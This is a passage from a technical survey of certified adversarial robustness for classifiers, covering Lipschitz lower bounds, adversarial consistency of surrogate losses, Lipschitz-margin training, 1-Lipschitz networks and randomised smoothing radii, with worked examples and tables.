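The Bregman divergence is squared error when $\psi(y)=\|y\|^2$ and cross-entropy when $\psi(y)=\sum_k y_k\log y_k$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Bregman divergences are essentially the losses for which the best prediction is the conditional mean of $y$, which in classification is the vector of the labels' true probabilities. The zero-one loss is not a Bregman divergence, because any prediction that picks the most probable label minimizes its expected value.

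Call the expected loss of the best prediction the noise level. For cross-entropy it is the conditional entropy of the label given the input. A model overfits by $\xi$ if its average training loss is more than $\xi$ below the noise level. With $N$ training examples, $d$ input dimensions, $m$ parameters and $K$ classes, the law states that with high probability every model that overfits by $\xi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least

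$$L \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\xi}{K}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{m}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where $c$ depends on the loss and the data distribution. Quadrupling the number of parameters therefore halves the minimum steepness.

The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry here means that every $L$-Lipschitz function stays close to its mean with high probability, with a typical deviation of order $L/\sqrt d$. The parameters must also be bounded, and the outputs must be Lipschitz in the parameters.

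To prove the law, Das and colleagues split the loss minus the noise level into several terms. One is never negative, and others average out over a large sample for all models at once. The remaining term multiplies the label noise by the deviation of the model's output from its mean, and a model can overfit substantially only by matching this noise. Isoperimetry keeps the deviations small, so the chance that a fixed model matches the noise falls exponentially in $Nd\,\xi^2/L^2$. A covering argument extends the claim to all parameter settings, which multiplies the probability bound by a factor that grows exponentially in $m$. This step can fail for discrete labels, but it works here because nearby parameters give similar losses.

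The cross-entropy version requires the scores before softmax to lie between $-M$ and $M$, and every label to have probability at least $\alpha>0$ at every input. The value of $\alpha$ affects only the number of training examples needed, which grows with the square of

$$\max\{1+2M+\log K,\; 1+|\log\alpha|\}.$$

With ten classes and $M=5$, $\alpha$ makes no difference unless it is below about 5 in a million. But $\alpha$ cannot be zero, which excludes data whose labels are certain. Low noise also leaves little room to overfit, because cross-entropy cannot be negative, so $\xi$ cannot exceed the noise level. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.001$, the noise level could be as low as 0.071.

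Das and colleagues treat the scores before softmax separately. The general theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities after softmax, but this bound is weak because the proof multiplies the model's Lipschitz constant by the steepest slope of the logarithm, which can be as large as $Ke^{2M}$ when probabilities are small. Taking the logarithm of a softmax output largely undoes the softmax, so if the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, each log-probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2L$. Using this $2L$ bound improves the result for the scores by a factor of order $Ke^{2M}$, which is about 220,000 in the example with ten classes and $M=5$.

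A lower bound on steepness does not imply a lower bound on adversarial risk, because shrinking an overfitted network's scores makes them less steep without changing any predicted label. The law might not apply to the shrunken scores, since they may not fit the training labels closely enough in cross-entropy. The theorem therefore concerns the scores and the loss used to train them, and Das and colleagues leave the worst-case loss on new data as an open problem.

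### Losses without a Lipschitz constant

*Concave Certificates* removes the need for a Lipschitz or differentiable loss. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of size $t$ can cause at any input in the sample, and let $C(t)$ be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $\Delta(t)$. If an attacker may shift the data by a 1-Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$, the average loss rises by at most $C(\varepsilon)$. This bound holds even if the attacker moves some inputs much further than others, because the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average distance.

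The gain is large for functions that level off. For the sigmoid $\sigma(kx)$, the paper's rules give the certificate $\tanh(kt/4)$. In the earlier example with $k=100$ and radius $t=0.2$, the certificate is 0.9999, which matches the actual rise, whereas the Lipschitz bound was 5.

For deep networks, the paper computes a certificate for each layer and combines them. These certificates are tighter than the ones Lipschitz constants give for softmax and normalisation layers, but not for linear layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) or cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The paper's examples of losses with infinite slope come from regression.

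As $k$ grows, the sigmoid's certificate tends to 1 at every positive radius. Applying the construction to the zero-one loss on a finite sample does somewhat better. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance to error among the correctly classified inputs. Then $\Delta$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $d_{\min}$, and

$$C(t)=\min(1,\;t/d_{\min}).$$

This is finite, but one vulnerable input can make it far too large. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 inputs right, and one lies 0.01 from an error while the others lie 1 away. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the certificate gives an upper bound of 1 on the increase in risk, whereas the best attack raises it by about 0.011.

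For an ordinary attack of radius $\varepsilon$, adding the sample error rate to the paper's lower bound on the rise gives the adversarial risk on the sample, so for the zero-one loss the method gives back the quantity it was meant to bound.

### Adversarial consistency

Even if a surrogate loss gives an upper bound on adversarial risk for every classifier, minimising that bound may not minimise adversarial risk. A surrogate is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if every sequence of score functions that brings the expected worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also does so for adversarial risk. It is simply called adversarially consistent if this holds for every distribution.

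Whether a surrogate has this property depends on its behaviour at a single input. If label $+1$ has probability $\eta$ there, a score $z$ has an expected surrogate loss of $\eta\,\varphi(z)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-z)$. Write $C^*_\varphi(\eta)$ for the smallest value of this expression over all $z$. Without an attacker, Frank proves, the surrogate is consistent exactly when $C^*_\varphi(\eta)<\varphi(0)$ for every $\eta\ne\tfrac12$. In other words, a score of zero must not be optimal when one label is more likely than the other. For the adversarial case, Frank cites a theorem by Frank and Niles-Weed with the criterion

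$$C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12) < \varphi(0).$$

A zero score must therefore be suboptimal even when the labels are equally likely. Without an attacker, a zero score does no harm in this case, because either label is wrong half the time. Under attack, scores near zero can have different signs at neighbouring inputs, so the attacker can cause errors in both classes.

No convex loss meets the criterion. The graph of a convex function never lies above the line joining two of its points, so

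$$\tfrac12\big(\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)\big)\ge\varphi(0)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

The table applies the criterion to several losses, including the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls linearly to 0 at $\rho$, and remains 0 for larger scores.

| Loss | $\varphi(z)$ | $\varphi(0)$ | $C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12)$ | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
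| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{z})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{z-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1,\max(0,1-z/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ordinary sigmoid fails even though it isn't convex. Its values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1, so every score has the same expected loss when $\eta=\tfrac12$.

### A counterexample for convex losses

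Frank describes a distribution, originally from Meunier and colleagues, on which convex losses fail. Both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. The input gives no information about the label, so no classifier can have a risk below ½. Labelling every input $+1$ achieves a risk of ½ even under attack.

Now consider the score function

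$$s_n(x)=\begin{cases} -1/n & x=0,\\ \phantom{-}1/n & x\neq0.\end{cases}$$

Every input in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the origin, so the attacker can move an input from class $+1$ to the origin, where the score is negative. For an input from class $-1$, the attacker chooses any other allowed point, where the score is positive. Every attack succeeds, so the adversarial risk is 1.

Yet the worst-case surrogate loss is $\varphi(-1/n)$ for both classes and tends to $\varphi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For a convex loss, $\varphi(0)$ is the lowest value any score function can reach on this distribution. The sequence therefore minimises the surrogate in the limit while having the worst possible adversarial risk.

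With the logistic loss, $s_{10}$ has a surrogate risk of about 0.744, compared with 0.694 for a constant score of 0.1. The constant score has the lower surrogate risk at every $n$, but the gap vanishes as $n$ grows because both risks approach 0.693. The adversarial risks still differ, at 1 for $s_n$ and ½ for the constant score.

The same result holds for a continuous function, without the isolated point at the origin. Take $(\|x\|-\varepsilon/2)/n$ as the score. An attacker can reach both positive and negative scores from any input in the ball, so the adversarial risk is again 1. Yet as $n$ grows, the Lipschitz constant $1/n$ tends to zero and a convex surrogate approaches its minimum.

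The worst-case $\rho$-margin loss of $s_n$ is 1 at every $n$, whereas a constant score of $\rho$ has a worst-case loss of ½. Minimising this surrogate therefore rules out the sequence $s_n$.

However, the $\rho$-margin loss isn't convex. It is flat at 1 for all negative scores, so an input that the attacker pushes past the boundary contributes no gradient, just as under the zero-one loss. The gradient is nonzero only for scores between 0 and $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ widens this range, and a smaller one makes the loss steeper and closer to the zero-one loss. The shifted sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere, but the slope is only about 0.0025 at a score of −5. Convexity helps most with linear models, because it makes training them a convex problem. Training a deep network isn't a convex problem even with a convex loss, so the main disadvantage there is the missing gradients.

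### When convex losses are consistent

Defenders of convex losses can reply that the counterexample is unusual, since real classes rarely have exactly the same distribution. Frank makes this precise by asking whether the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique.

A two-class classifier can be described by the set of inputs it labels $+1$. Two sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ that both have the lowest possible adversarial risk are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies within $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal. This means that the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree can be relabeled in any way without raising the adversarial risk. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. For data with a probability density, a loss that is consistent without attack but has $C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12)=\varphi(0)$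 is adversarially consistent exactly when this uniqueness holds.

In the ball example, labelling every input $+1$ is optimal, and so is labelling every input $-1$. The set containing every input except the origin lies between the two but has adversarial risk 1, so uniqueness fails.

Suppose the attacker moves points in each class by up to $\varepsilon$ to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible, and let $\eta^*$ be the probability of label $+1$ at a given point after the move. Another equivalent condition for the optimal classifier to be unique up to degeneracy is that some optimal attack leaves no probability mass where $\eta^*=\tfrac12$.

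Two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1 illustrate the condition. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the optimal attack shifts the means to 0.4 and 0.6. The labels are then equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero, so the logistic loss is adversarially consistent. Consistency first fails in this example at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the two distributions coincide, $\eta^*$ is ½ everywhere, and no classifier can do better than guessing. But Frank cites another distribution on which uniqueness fails even though the original label probabilities stay away from ½.

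### How small must the surrogate risk be?

Consistency concerns a limit, and a trained model never quite reaches it. Frank (2025) therefore bounds the excess adversarial risk, meaning the amount above the lowest achievable value, in terms of the excess worst-case surrogate loss. Suppose some optimal attack on the surrogate keeps $\eta^*$ at least $a$ away from ½ almost everywhere, and $C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12-a)<\varphi(0)$. Then

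$$\text{excess adversarial risk} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi(0)-C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12-a)}\times\text{excess surrogate risk}.$$

For an adversarially consistent loss, one can take $a=0$, so the bound applies to every distribution. The general formula gives a factor of about 5.2 for the $\rho$-margin loss, but Frank cites an earlier result that lowers it to 1. No smaller factor is possible, because both excesses are exactly ½ in the ball example.

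For convex losses, the factor depends heavily on $a$:

| Distance $a$ of $\eta^*$ from ½ | Factor for hinge loss | Factor for logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 520 |
| 0.01 | 130 | 13,000 |

In Frank's example with $a=0.25$, the inputs lie in two intervals, and label $+1$ has probability ¼ in the left one and ¾ in the right one. If the gap between the intervals is at least $2\varepsilon$, the attacker gains nothing by moving any input. An excess logistic loss of 0.01 then guarantees an excess adversarial risk of at most 0.2.

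In the normal example, $\eta^*$ comes arbitrarily close to ½, so no positive $a$ works. Frank has another bound for such cases, which requires only uniqueness up to degeneracy. It depends on how much probability mass the optimal attack places where $\eta^*$ is within $z$ of ½. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_0<\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma\ge(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sqrt2$, this mass is at most

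$$\frac{16\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

With means 0 and 1 and $\sigma=1$, the coefficient of $z$ is 80 at $\varepsilon=0.4$ and 800 at $\varepsilon=0.49$, and it goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5.

This guarantee is very weak. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, inserting the estimate into Frank's formula for the logistic loss guarantees an excess adversarial risk below ½ only once the excess surrogate risk is around $10^{-11}$. Loose constants may explain part of the weakness. Frank attributes one factor of 6 to the method of proof and leaves open whether the bounds are optimal. For convex losses with overlapping classes, the theorem shows that the excess adversarial risk goes to zero as the excess surrogate risk does, but it gives little assurance about a model trained to ordinary precision.

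### Restricted families of classifiers

Frank's theorems allow any score function, but a real model has a fixed architecture. Zhong studies $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds, which compare a classifier with the best one in a given family $\mathcal H$, such as linear models or networks with one hidden layer.

The negative result covers the worst-case versions of all convex losses and of symmetric losses such as the ordinary sigmoid. It applies to any family that contains the zero function and can label the whole ball around at least one input either way. Suppose a non-decreasing function $g$ satisfies

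$$\text{excess adversarial risk}\le g(\text{excess surrogate risk})$$

for every distribution and every classifier in the family. Then $g$ is at least ½ everywhere, even at zero. Minimising the surrogate perfectly could therefore still leave an excess adversarial risk of ½.

The problem arises only under attack. Without attacks, if the family contains the best possible classifier, the excess zero-one risk is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess cross-entropy}}$ for any number of classes. For example, an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.2.

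Zhong also derives positive results of the form

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+M_{01} \;\le\; c\,\big(R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi(\mathcal H)+M_\varphi\big).$$

Here $R_\varphi$ is the expected worst-case surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value within the family. The minimisability gaps $M_{01}$ and $M_\varphi$ measure how much worse the best single classifier does than an imaginary one that could use a different member of the family for every input. For linear models with the $\rho$-margin loss, $c=\rho/\min(B,\rho)$, where $B$ is the largest constant term the models may use. If $B=0.1$, then $c=10$ when $\rho=1$ and $c=1$ when $\rho=0.1$.

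Hinge and sigmoid losses also have bounds of this kind if the original label probabilities stay at least $\beta$ away from ½, a condition named after Massart. The factor for the hinge loss with linear models is

$$c=\frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta\,\min(B,1)}.$$

This seems to conflict with Frank's remark that clear labels do not guarantee consistency. The gaps resolve the conflict.

In one example, the inputs 0.01 and −0.01 are equally common, with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and an attack radius of 0.02. The labels contain no noise, so $\beta=\tfrac12$. Since the attacker can move both inputs to 0, the average worst-case hinge loss is at least 1 for every score function. The linear score $x/n$ approaches this minimum loss of 1 as $n$ grows, but its adversarial risk is 1, while a constant score has an adversarial risk of ½. Convex losses can therefore fail for linear models on noiseless data if the attacker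 can make the two classes indistinguishable.

If we could choose a different score function for each input, the worst-case loss would be zero for both the hinge and the zero-one loss. The hinge gap is therefore 1 and the zero-one gap is ½. With $B\ge1$ the factor $c$ is 1, so even at the surrogate's minimum the bound allows an excess adversarial risk of $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, which is the excess risk of $x/n$. For the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho\le B$, both gaps are ½ and cancel, so minimising the surrogate guarantees the lowest adversarial risk.

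### Smooth adversarial losses

Zhong looks for a loss that is easier to train than the $\rho$-margin loss but keeps a similar guarantee. For a classifier with $K$ classes, let $G(x,y)$ list the gaps between the true label's score and each of the other scores. The smooth adversarial loss is

$$\ell\big(s(x)/\rho,\;y\big) \;+\; \nu\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|G(x',y)-G(x,y)\big\|_2, \qquad \nu\ge\frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{\rho}.$$

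The first part is a smooth loss at the original input, for example cross-entropy. The second penalises the largest change an attack can cause in the gaps. Their sum is an upper bound on a multi-class version of the worst-case $\rho$-margin loss, for which Zhong proves a linear $\mathcal H$-consistency bound. The sum can therefore replace the $\rho$-margin loss in that bound as the measure of the trained classifier.

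However, the bound still compares the smooth loss with the minimum of the $\rho$-margin loss, which may be much lower than the smooth loss can reach. In the ball example, the smooth loss with cross-entropy as its first part cannot fall below $\log2$. The functions $s_n$ approach this value because their scores and the changes in their gaps both shrink to zero. Their adversarial risk is still 1, so the smooth loss isn't adversarially consistent.

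The same calculation applies to TRADES, a training method based on splitting adversarial risk into ordinary risk and the risk from label changes near the data. Its usual objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty for differences between the predicted probabilities at $x$ and at $x'$. For $s_n$, all predicted probabilities approach ½, so the penalty approaches zero and the objective approaches its minimum of $\log 2$.

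In experiments with image classifiers, Zhong reports that the smooth adversarial losses significantly outperformed TRADES in every setting tested. Zhong compares accuracy on unaltered inputs and under two strong attacks, averaged over three runs. Neither the smooth losses nor TRADES is adversarially consistent on all distributions, so that property cannot explain the advantage.

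## Dividing the score margin by the smoothness of the scores

A surrogate loss combines the margin by which the true label's score exceeds the others with how quickly the scores change with the input. Keeping these two quantities separate guarantees, for each input, that the predicted label stays the same until an attacker has moved the input far enough to reduce the margin to zero.

### The certified radius

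Let $s(x)$ be the vector of all the scores, $m(x)$ the score margin, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $s$, with changes in both the input and the scores measured by Euclidean length. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a safe radius in three steps:

1. A perturbation $v$ changes the score vector by at most $L\|v\|$.
2. To change the label, the attacker must close the gap between the leading score and some rival. If the leading score falls by $a$ and the rival rises by $b$, then $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le L\|v\|$, because $a$ and $b$ are two entries of the same change.
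3. For a given $a^2+b^2$, the sum $a+b$ is largest when $a=b$. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|v\|$.

The label cannot change while this is smaller than the margin, so the certified radius is

$$r(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

In the three-class example, the scores are $x_1$, $-x_1$ and $x_2$, and the margin at $(0.6,0.2)$ is 0.4. A unit step along $x_1$ changes two scores by 1 each, so it moves the score vector by $\sqrt2$, the most that any unit step can. Therefore $L=\sqrt2$, and the certified radius is $0.4/(\sqrt2 L)=0.2$. The true distance to the boundary is 0.283. The certified radius is smaller because $L$ comes from the direction in which scores 1 and 2 move apart fastest, while the nearest boundary is with class 3.

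Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats each competing class separately. Let $w_i$ be the last-layer weights for score $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ be the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. The gap between scores $i$ and $j$ then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_i-w_j\|$. The example has no earlier layers, so $L_{\text{sub}}=1$, and this version gives the exact distance of 0.283.

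For other norms, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, replace $1/\sqrt2$ with $c=2^{1/p}/2$, where $p$ is the norm's index. At the same input the results are:

| Norm | $c$ | $L$ of the score vector | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.2 | 0.283 |
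| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number scales the margin and $L$ equally, so their ratio stays the same and avoids the rescaling problem that rules out using the Lipschitz constant alone.

A correctly classified input whose certified radius exceeds $\varepsilon$ is safe from every attack of radius $\varepsilon$. This gives a bound on adversarial risk:

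$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;R_0(f)+\Pr\big[\,f(x)=y\ \text{and}\ r(x)\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

The true accuracy under attack lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy against any particular attack (*LiST*, 2026). *The Price of Robustness* uses an averaged form of the ratio, called normalised co-stability, in its theorem for infinite families of classifiers.

### Training for a larger certified radius

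Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss. The user chooses a target radius $r_0$. Before computing the loss on a training example, the algorithm adds $\sqrt2\,r_0L$ to every score except the true label's. The true label then has the highest score only if its certified radius exceeds $r_0$. Scaling up the scores doesn't help meet this condition, because the added term grows in proportion. If $r_0$ is set too high, the network can do no better than output the same scores for every input.

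The algorithm needs a value for $L$, but computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead bound the constant of each layer. They multiply the bounds of successive layers and add those of parallel branches whose outputs the network sums. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The algorithm finds it by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. Weights change little between training updates, so one iteration per update is enough. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

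The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about one million, although the true constant is still 1.

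Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small image classifier. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times as large. They split the discrepancy into three factors:

| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layerwise bound instead of the true Lipschitz constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
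| Constant for all inputs instead of one for the neighbourhood | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local certificate instead of the smallest perturbation found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. These estimates may be too low, so 39.9 may overstate the first factor. Lipschitz-margin training still raised the median certified radius to 1.02, more than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. The training made the network smoother and its layerwise bound much tighter.

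A loose bound can also harm training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, argue that training with one restricts the network more than necessary, which lowers ordinary accuracy. They propose bounds that need to hold only near the input. For example, such a bound can ignore a ReLU unit that stays at zero throughout that neighbourhood, because the unit passes on no change.

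### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 also avoids a loose product. For the Euclidean norm, the usual design combines orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, with an activation that sorts values in pairs, which only reorders them. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. With two classes and a single score $s(x)$, the certified radius is $|s(x)|$. In either case, a certificate takes no more computation than a prediction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports training 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with one to two billion parameters.

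Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that such a strict constraint need not make a classifier less accurate, although critics of these networks had objected that it must. Any ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and dividing its scores by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function that assigns exactly the same labels. The constraint can make a regression model less accurate, because that model has to output particular numbers.

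This rescaling leaves the certificates as small as before. A better choice of scores is the signed distance function, which equals the distance to the decision boundary on the positive side and minus that distance on the negative side. It yields the same labels, apart from possible ties on the boundary itself. It is also 1-Lipschitz. For two inputs on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. For two inputs $x$ and $z$ on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point $b$, so

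$$|d(x)-d(z)|\;\le\;\|x-b\|+\|b-z\|\;=\;\|x-z\|.$$

The signed distance $d(x)$ from $x$ to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score, and its certificate $|d(x)|$ is the exact distance to the boundary. So every two-class classifier, however jagged its boundary, has a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same labels and perfect certificates. But writing this score down requires knowing the distances that the certificate was meant to bound, so training still has to find a good score.

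Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the reported drop in accuracy to the loss. Suppose the inputs are 0.1 and −0.1, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The best 1-Lipschitz score is $s(x)=x$, which classifies both correctly. Yet its average logistic loss is 0.644, barely below the 0.693 of a constant score of zero. Multiplying the score by 50 inside the loss function reduces the loss to 0.007. A large multiplier, or inverse temperature, makes training favour accuracy, while a small one makes it favour large certificates, even if that means misclassifying some inputs. With suitable settings, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% training accuracy on images with random labels, so the constraint did not stop it from fitting very complicated boundaries.

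*LiST* is less favourable to a fixed constant, arguing that holding $L$ at 1 often keeps networks from reaching the large margins that certification needs. It changes $L$ instead, which both papers agree is equivalent to changing the temperature. Rescaling leaves the ratio of margin to $L$ unchanged, so a larger $L$ can only help through its effect on the loss.

### Different scores for the same labels

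The ratio is immune to multiplication, but other changes to the scores can alter it without altering any label. Take the classifier that predicts the sign of $x$, for inputs between −3 and 3. At $x=2$ the distance to the boundary is 2, but three scores with the right sign give three different certificates:

| Score | Value at $x=2$ | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
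| $\tanh(x)$ | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| $x^3$ | 8 | 27 | 0.30 |

With several classes, adding the same function to every score can change the certified radius. In the three-class example, adding $10x_2$ to all three scores leaves every gap unchanged, but the Lipschitz constant of the score vector rises from 1.4 to 17.9, and the certified radius falls from 0.2 to 0.016. The radius computed separately for each rival class does not change, because the added term cancels in each gap.

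A small ratio is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is vulnerable, because the scores may just be a poor description of the classifier. A large ratio proves robustness, since the certified radius never exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary.

### A limit for standard Lipschitz networks

For attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, some architectures make good certificates impossible. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues study what they call standard Lipschitz networks. In each layer, the absolute weights into any neuron sum to at most 1, and the activation acts on each neuron separately with a slope of at most 1.

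Their test cases are inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different inputs of this kind are 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can label them all correctly with a certified radius of ½. But consider the OR function, which is true when at least one entry is 1. Let $e_i$ be the input whose only 1 is in position $i$. The following argument shows why a standard Lipschitz network does badly:

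1. For a neuron in the first layer, going from the all-zero input to $e_i$ changes the output by at most the absolute weight on entry $i$. Summed over all $i$, these changes are at most 1.
2. A neuron in a later layer combines earlier neurons with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. Its changes therefore also sum to at most 1.
3. The final score obeys the same limit, so for at least one $i$ it changes by no more than $1/d$.
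4. The score must have opposite signs at the all-zero input and at $e_i$. At one of them it is therefore within $1/(2d)$ of zero, which limits the certified radius there to $1/(2d)$.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones in its input, including AND, parity and majority. For a 28×28 image with black and white pixels, the limit is 0.0006 instead of ½.

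The limit applies to the certificate, and the network itself may be much more robust. With two inputs, OR corresponds to the score $\max(x_1,x_2)-\tfrac12$. A ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly as

$$\tfrac12\big[(x_1+x_2)_+-(-x_1-x_2)_+ +(x_1-x_2)_+ +(x_2-x_1)_+\big],$$

where $(t)_+$ is $t$ if positive and zero otherwise. All four inputs are then ½ from the boundary, the best possible distance. But each of the two layers has an $\ell_\infty$ constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius only ⅛. No other choice of weights could raise it above ¼.

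Several architectures escape the limit by building comparisons between inputs into the neurons:

- GroupSort networks sort groups of values. The practical version sorts only pairs, so it needs many layers. Computing the maximum of $d$ inputs takes a depth that grows with $\log_2 d$, and computing arbitrary functions of zeros and ones takes a depth proportional to $d$.
- The $\ell_\infty$-distance network, introduced by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, has neurons that output the $\ell_\infty$ distance between their input and a stored vector, plus a constant. Each neuron is 1-Lipschitz, and two layers can represent any function of zeros and ones.
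- SortNet sorts all the inputs to a neuron and takes a weighted sum, which covers both of the other designs. Sorting is slow, so the practical version uses weights that shrink geometrically. For non-negative inputs, the weighted sum then equals the average result of deleting inputs at random and taking the largest one left, so training can use random deletions instead of sorting.

In experiments by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, SortNet consistently certified more test images than earlier Lipschitz networks. It uses the same certificate as those networks, so the result supports the researchers' view that the architecture was the obstacle.

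### Smooth scores from labels alone

Every certificate so far needs access to the scores and a bound on their smoothness. Randomised smoothing needs neither, because it creates new scores from the labels. It adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, records the label each time, and predicts the most frequent one. Let $Z$ be a vector of independent standard normal variables and $\sigma$ the noise level. The vote share of class $k$ and the smoothed classifier are

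$$p_k(x)=\Pr[f(x+\sigma Z)=k],\qquad g(x)=\arg\max_k p_k(x).$$

For example, if a classifier predicts the sign of a single number $x$, its labels jump at zero, but the vote share of the positive class is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the vote share gives $x/\sigma$, a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that no base classifier $f$, in any number of dimensions, can produce a steeper slope. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the vote share changes at the rate

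$$u\cdot\nabla p_k(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x+\sigma Z)=k\}\;(Z\cdot u)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no derivative of $f$, because moving the input is the same as moving the centre of the noise, and the noise has a smooth density.

For a given vote share $p$, this rate is largest if the votes for class $k$ come from exactly the noise vectors with the largest $Z\cdot u$. Since $Z\cdot u$ is a standard normal variable, those are the vectors with $Z\cdot u\ge-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The expectation is then $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_k(x))$ is the slope of $p_k$ divided by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so this factor cancels and the slope is at most $1/\sigma$.

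Now let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two largest vote shares at $x$. A perturbation of length $t$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $t/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $t/\sigma$. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This radius is again a score margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The divisor is 2 rather than $\sqrt2$ because the proof bounds the change in each score separately instead of the change in the whole vector. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$.

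The inverse CDF matters because the result again depends on the choice of scores. The vote shares themselves have a slope of at most $\phi(0)/\sigma\approx0.4/\sigma$, which also gives a valid certificate. For $\sigma=0.5$ the two compare as follows:

| Vote shares | Radius from vote shares | Radius from inverse CDF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
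| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

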